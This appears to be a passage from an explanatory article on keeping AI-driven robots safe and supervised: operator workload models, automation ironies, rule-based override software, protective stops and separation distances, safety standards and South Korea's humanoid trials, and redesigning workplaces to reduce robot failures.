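Requests for help sometimes arrive together, and robots have to wait. The table shows results from a standard queueing model in which each robot stops at random, after an average of ten minutes of running, and interventions vary in length but average one minute.

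| Robots per operator | Time the operator is busy | Average wait before help starts | Time each robot is working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | None | 91% |
| 5 | 44% | 28 seconds | 87% |
| 8 | 66% | 65 seconds | 83% |
| 10 | 79% | 104 seconds | 79% |

With ten robots per operator, a stopped robot spends more time waiting for help than receiving it. The operator's only breaks are the gaps between requests. Eight robots would be more realistic, or fewer where a short wait could spoil the work, as in a kitchen.

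Operators can serve more robots if they share them. In the same model, having two operators share 20 robots cuts the average wait from 104 seconds to 65. This favours large remote centres over a single operator at each site.

In the model, robots stop independently, but in practice a new kind of packaging or a network fault can stop many at once. If ten robots stop together, the last one waits nine minutes for help. False alarms also add to the operator's work. The detector in the earlier example raised about 35 alarms an hour at one picking cell, so an operator would be too busy to cover two such cells.

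Cutting interventions from six an hour to one raises the upper limit from ten robots to 60, which greatly reduces cost. Christina Gomez-Terry of Plus One Robotics still expects robots to need human help in the long term, because people will keep producing packages and pallets of every shape, she told Robotics & Automation News. Her company sells supervised robots, so she has an interest in that view, but the long tail of rare events also supports it.

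### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified a problem with this arrangement in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the parts they don't know how to automate to people. Operators therefore have harder work than in the original job, and they get less practice at it.

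Bainbridge also pointed out that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. Even a motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

The hat shop fits her description. The manual covered the common faults, so the expert received the rare ones, some of them caused by software bugs or customers' unexpected behaviour. Even the expert often couldn't solve these quickly, so he or she gave the local worker a temporary fix, then searched the robot's sensor records for the cause.

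Porfirio and colleagues also describe a university help-desk robot with a rare software fault that sometimes made it wave its arms indefinitely. One day the person in charge went to a meeting and no one else was available, so the robot was unsupervised for several hours. The fault occurred during that time, and the joints were overheating when someone returned.

Human help can also take far more time than the intervention itself. At a fundraising event, one of the researchers steered a robot on stage for four and a half minutes, after about ten hours of rehearsal and safety preparation. At a museum, security guards ended up protecting a robot, though they hadn't been hired to do that. A company that counts only its remote operators' hours could miss this work. These are the researchers' own experiences with robots that mostly talked to people, so they don't show how much hidden work a warehouse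 robot creates.

Even people who watch a robot closely may miss its mistakes. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable water bottle in the bin. In one video, it threw away a reusable thermos instead, and 42% of the viewers thought it had succeeded.

The viewers also bet money on whether the robot would succeed next time. Their confidence, on a scale from −5 to 5, fell by an average of 3.4 points after the robot failed to grasp the bottle and by 2.5 after it froze. It hardly changed after the robot threw away the thermos. The differences between types of failure narrowly missed the study's threshold for strong evidence, and trained operators would probably notice more. But the pattern is worrying because VLAs often fail by moving smoothly towards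 the wrong object.

Bainbridge's argument applies less to remote centres while robots are still unreliable. An operator with eight robots handles about 40 requests an hour, which provides plenty of practice and leaves little time for idle watching. The problem grows as the robots improve. An operator who looks after ten picking cells would encounter a one-in-10-million event only about once every 208 working days, and would be unlikely to remember what worked last time. Remote centres could let operators rehearse with recordings of rare events, much as pilots practise engine failures in a simulator.

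### Software that overrides the policy

A company can also put simpler software between the learned policy and the motors. This software checks each movement the policy proposes against fixed limits. If a movement exceeds them, the software slows it down, replaces it with a programmed movement or stops the arm.

Engineers can test a short list of rules much more thoroughly than a neural network with billions of parameters. A rule that limits the arm to 0.25 metres a second still applies when the robot handles a torn bag, even if nobody thought of torn bags. Nomagic follows this approach by surrounding its VLA with conventional software.

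| What the software checks | Problem it can catch | Problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the gripper | An arm pressing against a shelf | A grip that suits a tin but crushes a paper cup |
| Speed and position | An arm that leaves its working area | A slow movement towards the wrong object |
| Weight | A carton stuck to a bag of coffee | Black earbuds in place of white ones |
| Number of items | Two boxes in a tote that should hold one | One box that is leaking |

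Weight checks can miss errors and reject normal items. Suppose a bag of coffee should weigh 500 g, and the software allows 20 g either way because bags vary. A 60 g carton stuck to the bag triggers the check, but a 10 g sachet doesn't. If engineers reduce the allowance to 5 g, the software will catch the sachet but also reject some ordinary bags. The check also needs a correct weight for every product, which someone has to measure and update when the packaging changes.

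The rules can't be used to judge whether an action makes sense. A position limit would have kept AGIBOT's cleaning robot inside the Shanghai shop, but it wouldn't have helped the robot tell a customer's food from rubbish. Limits on force, speed or weight wouldn't have helped with that either, because all three are ordinary whichever one the robot throws away.

The software must also act early enough. An arm that needs 15 cm to stop has to start braking 15 cm before it reaches the limit. An arm programmed to put an object down must begin while it still has a firm grip and somewhere to put the object.

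When the policy can't continue, setting the item aside often disrupts work less than calling someone immediately. If the picking cell sets aside 1% of its 600 picks an hour, it will have 48 items waiting after eight hours. At 30 seconds each, a worker can deal with them all in 24 minutes. The number of failures stays the same, but nobody has to interrupt other work six times an hour. However, a customer's order may have to wait for the missing item, and some kitchen tasks, such as frying an egg, can't be set aside partway through.

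### When is it safe to stop?

People need stronger protection than products do, so industrial robots have a *protective stop*, which halts the robot when a safety sensor detects a danger, such as someone opening a gate. It differs from an emergency stop, which a person triggers by pressing a button.

*Separation monitoring* lets people and robots share a space without a fence. Laser scanners or other safety sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before they can touch. In simplified form, the required distance is

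d = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + m,

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, t_r is the time the system takes to react, t_s is the time the robot takes to stop, b is its braking distance and m is a margin for sensor error and outstretched arms.

Suppose someone walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the margin is 20 cm. A robot moving at 1 metre a second, which takes 0.3 seconds and 15 cm to stop, needs about 1.1 metres of separation. If it moves at 0.25 metres a second and stops in 0.1 seconds, it needs about 56 cm. In a narrow restaurant kitchen, where cooks are usually less than a metre away, the robot would spend most of its time moving slowly or standing still.

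Both methods assume that a stopped robot is safe. This is usually true of an arm bolted to the floor, but there are important exceptions:

- **A hot pan:** the oil keeps heating after the arm stops, so the safety system also has to turn off the hob. If the robot is holding the pan, it may need to put it down first.
- **A held load:** cutting all power can release the vacuum in a suction gripper and drop a box on someone's foot. A gripper that needs power only to open avoids this.
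- **A balancing humanoid:** a two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so it will fall over if a safety system cuts the power.

Engineers can let a robot brake under control before the power goes off, or keep the power on while it stands still. A humanoid could crouch or sit down, but that takes time and requires working balance control. Some companies avoid the problem by putting the upper body on a wheeled base, as AGIBOT and Humanoid did in their trials.

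*Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), an opinion article in EHS Today, takes a position common among safety specialists and favours keeping safety systems independent of the AI that navigates. Otherwise, the same blurred image could lead the robot to misjudge a box and miss a person. The drawback of independence is that a simple scanner can't distinguish a worker from a trolley, so it has to stop the robot for both.

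### Rules for robots without fences

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. The new version includes guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace, which used to be in a separate document. The standard doesn't suit two-legged robots well because they can fall over when they stop. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance.

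Home robots come under a different standard, ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. In May 2026, a revision was close to final approval, according to IEEE Spectrum's *home robot safety is all about relationships* (2026). The revision deals with identifying hazards and assessing risks, but doesn't set limits or propose test methods. Two manufacturers could therefore assess the risk of a robot carrying a hot pan and reach different conclusions about how fast it may move.

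The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. This gives manufacturers another reason to use simpler software for safety functions. It is less clear how the rule applies to a neural network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

South Korea is testing humanoids before it has finished writing rules for them. In September 2025, a government committee approved the country's first tests of two-legged humanoids at industrial sites, according to Asia Business Daily's *Demonstration of Bipedal Humanoid Robot Equipped with AI*. A lack of standards had previously kept them out of these sites, the article reports. On 13 October 2026, the committee approved a trial of 20 mobile humanoids outside the safety fences that Korean rules normally require, as 서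 (2026) reports in *‘안전펜스’ 갇혔던 로봇, 족쇄 풀려*.

The robots come from the Korean company Robros and will work in the same spaces as people or next to them. PCWPlus' *Megjött a jövő* lists their jobs at four companies: cleaning parts for chip packaging, positioning car body panels, loading scaffolding brackets at a shipyard, and moving packaging for chilled deliveries. According to TechSpot, the trial exempts the robots from the rule on barriers but requires extra safeguards.

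A trial can lead to better rules. South Korea used to require fences or separate work areas for mobile collaborative robots, which are robot arms designed to work near people and mounted on moving bases. A trial in Daegu led to a national safety standard for them in November 2024 (Asia Business Daily, *The Path to Commercialization of Mobile Collaborative Robots Opened*, 2024).

This time, the government may expand deployment before the trial provides much evidence. It plans to buy and distribute about 1,700 robots in 2027, while officials are still reviewing draft safety and performance guidelines for humanoids, according to *휴머노이드 가이드라인 마련 착수* (Electronic Times, 2026). If the 20 trial robots each worked 2,000 hours without injuring anyone, the upper limit on the injury rate, by the rule of three, would be about one injury every 13,300 hours. At that rate, 1,700 robots working the same hours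 would injure about 255 people a year. The true rate could be far lower, but a trial of this size couldn't establish that.

Safety checks and regulation are also unfinished. On 4 November, Robros agreed with the safety company Safetics to develop a way of checking humanoids' safety on site, Edaily reports in *휴머노이드 안전하게 쓰려면* (2026). *로봇·피지컬 AI 입법 속도 내는데* (이, 2026) describes concerns that South Korea's ministries are regulating robots in different ways, and reports that questions about certification costs and liability for accidents are still unsettled.

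### Removing unusual events in advance

At the fundraising event, the robot's stage was about a metre high, and the team worried that the robot would roll off if it lost its wireless connection. They programmed it to stop when a sensor detected the edge, but the sensor could also trigger sudden stops in the wrong places. They asked the organisers to add a raised lip that the sensor could detect easily, which simplified the software's task.

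Companies redesign workplaces to reduce the variation robots face. Standard totes replace thousands of shapes with one or two, so a robot can use the same grip every time. Fixed stations hold the tote, the camera and the lights in known positions, which removes most changes in layout and lighting. Restricting the range of products keeps out the items most likely to tear, leak or roll away.

Keeping the most difficult products away from a robot can greatly reduce how often it fails. Suppose a picking cell makes 600 picks an hour and fails at 4% of picks for the most difficult fifth of products and 0.1% for the rest. If it handles all products equally often, it fails at 0.88% of picks, or about five times an hour. Without the difficult fifth, the same robot fails about once every 100 minutes.

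People then have to pick the remaining products, and many orders will need both a robot and a person. If the robot can handle any given product with 80% probability, it can complete a three-product order only about 51% of the time. The other orders have to go through a second station or wait while someone adds the missing items, which cancels some of the savings.

Standard containers also leave their contents as varied as before. AutoStore's robots only have to move identical bins, but a person or another robot still has to take a particular bag of coffee out of a bin.

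A redesigned workplace can also create new risks. The grocery company Ocado uses warehouses where large numbers of robots travel close together on a grid above the stock. In February 2019, a fire that began with a fault in a robot's charging equipment destroyed Ocado's warehouse in Andover. On 16 July 2021, three robots collided at its warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started another fire. Ocado said the damage covered less than 1% of the grid, but it still had to close the site temporarily and cancel orders. The grid removes most of the variety that makes robots fail, but with so many machines in one structure, a single fault can stop all of them.

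### Is it better to rebuild the workplace or improve the robot?

Rebuilding is usually the sensible choice for a large warehouse because it prevents whole categories of failure immediately, while better policies reduce them gradually and unpredictably. The robots with the strongest commercial records, such as Stretch and DYNA's napkin folder, all do narrow jobs.

Rebuilding a workplace for robots can also help the people who work there. Gomez-Terry observes that workers quietly compensate for flaws in a process, while a robot may fail every time the flaw appears. If a company automates one of 16 parcel lanes and finds that a certain type of parcel keeps jamming, it can fix the problem in the other 15 as well.

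The main objection to redesigning workplaces is that it confines robots to places worth rebuilding. Suppose the redesign costs $200,000 and the equipment runs for 4,000 hours a year for five years. A cell making 600 picks an hour spreads the cost over 12 million picks, or less than two cents each. A robot cook making 30 dishes an hour spreads it over 600,000 dishes, or 33 cents each. A family that cooks one dinner a day over the same five years would pay about $110 per dinner.

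Even in warehousing, most of the opportunities are in existing buildings, according to Gomez-Terry. In these buildings, a company has to fit the robot around old conveyors and low ceilings, often without stopping work. She expects this kind of integration to be one of the industry's next bottlenecks.

However, redesign can spread well beyond the first sites that pay for it. Shipping containers needed special cranes and ships, yet ports around the world now handle containers. Households have adapted to machines too. Many people buy dishwasher-safe plates and wash wooden bowls by hand, which in effect restricts the range of products the machine has to handle. But a dishwasher does only one job, and a household robot would need similar concessions for cooking, laundry and tidying. It would also have to share the room with children and pets, whose behaviour can't be standardised.

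Redesign may also slow the development of more general robots, because a robot collects no data about products it never handles. A warehouse could offset this by sending some difficult products to the robot during quiet hours, when an operator has time to help and a delayed order matters less.
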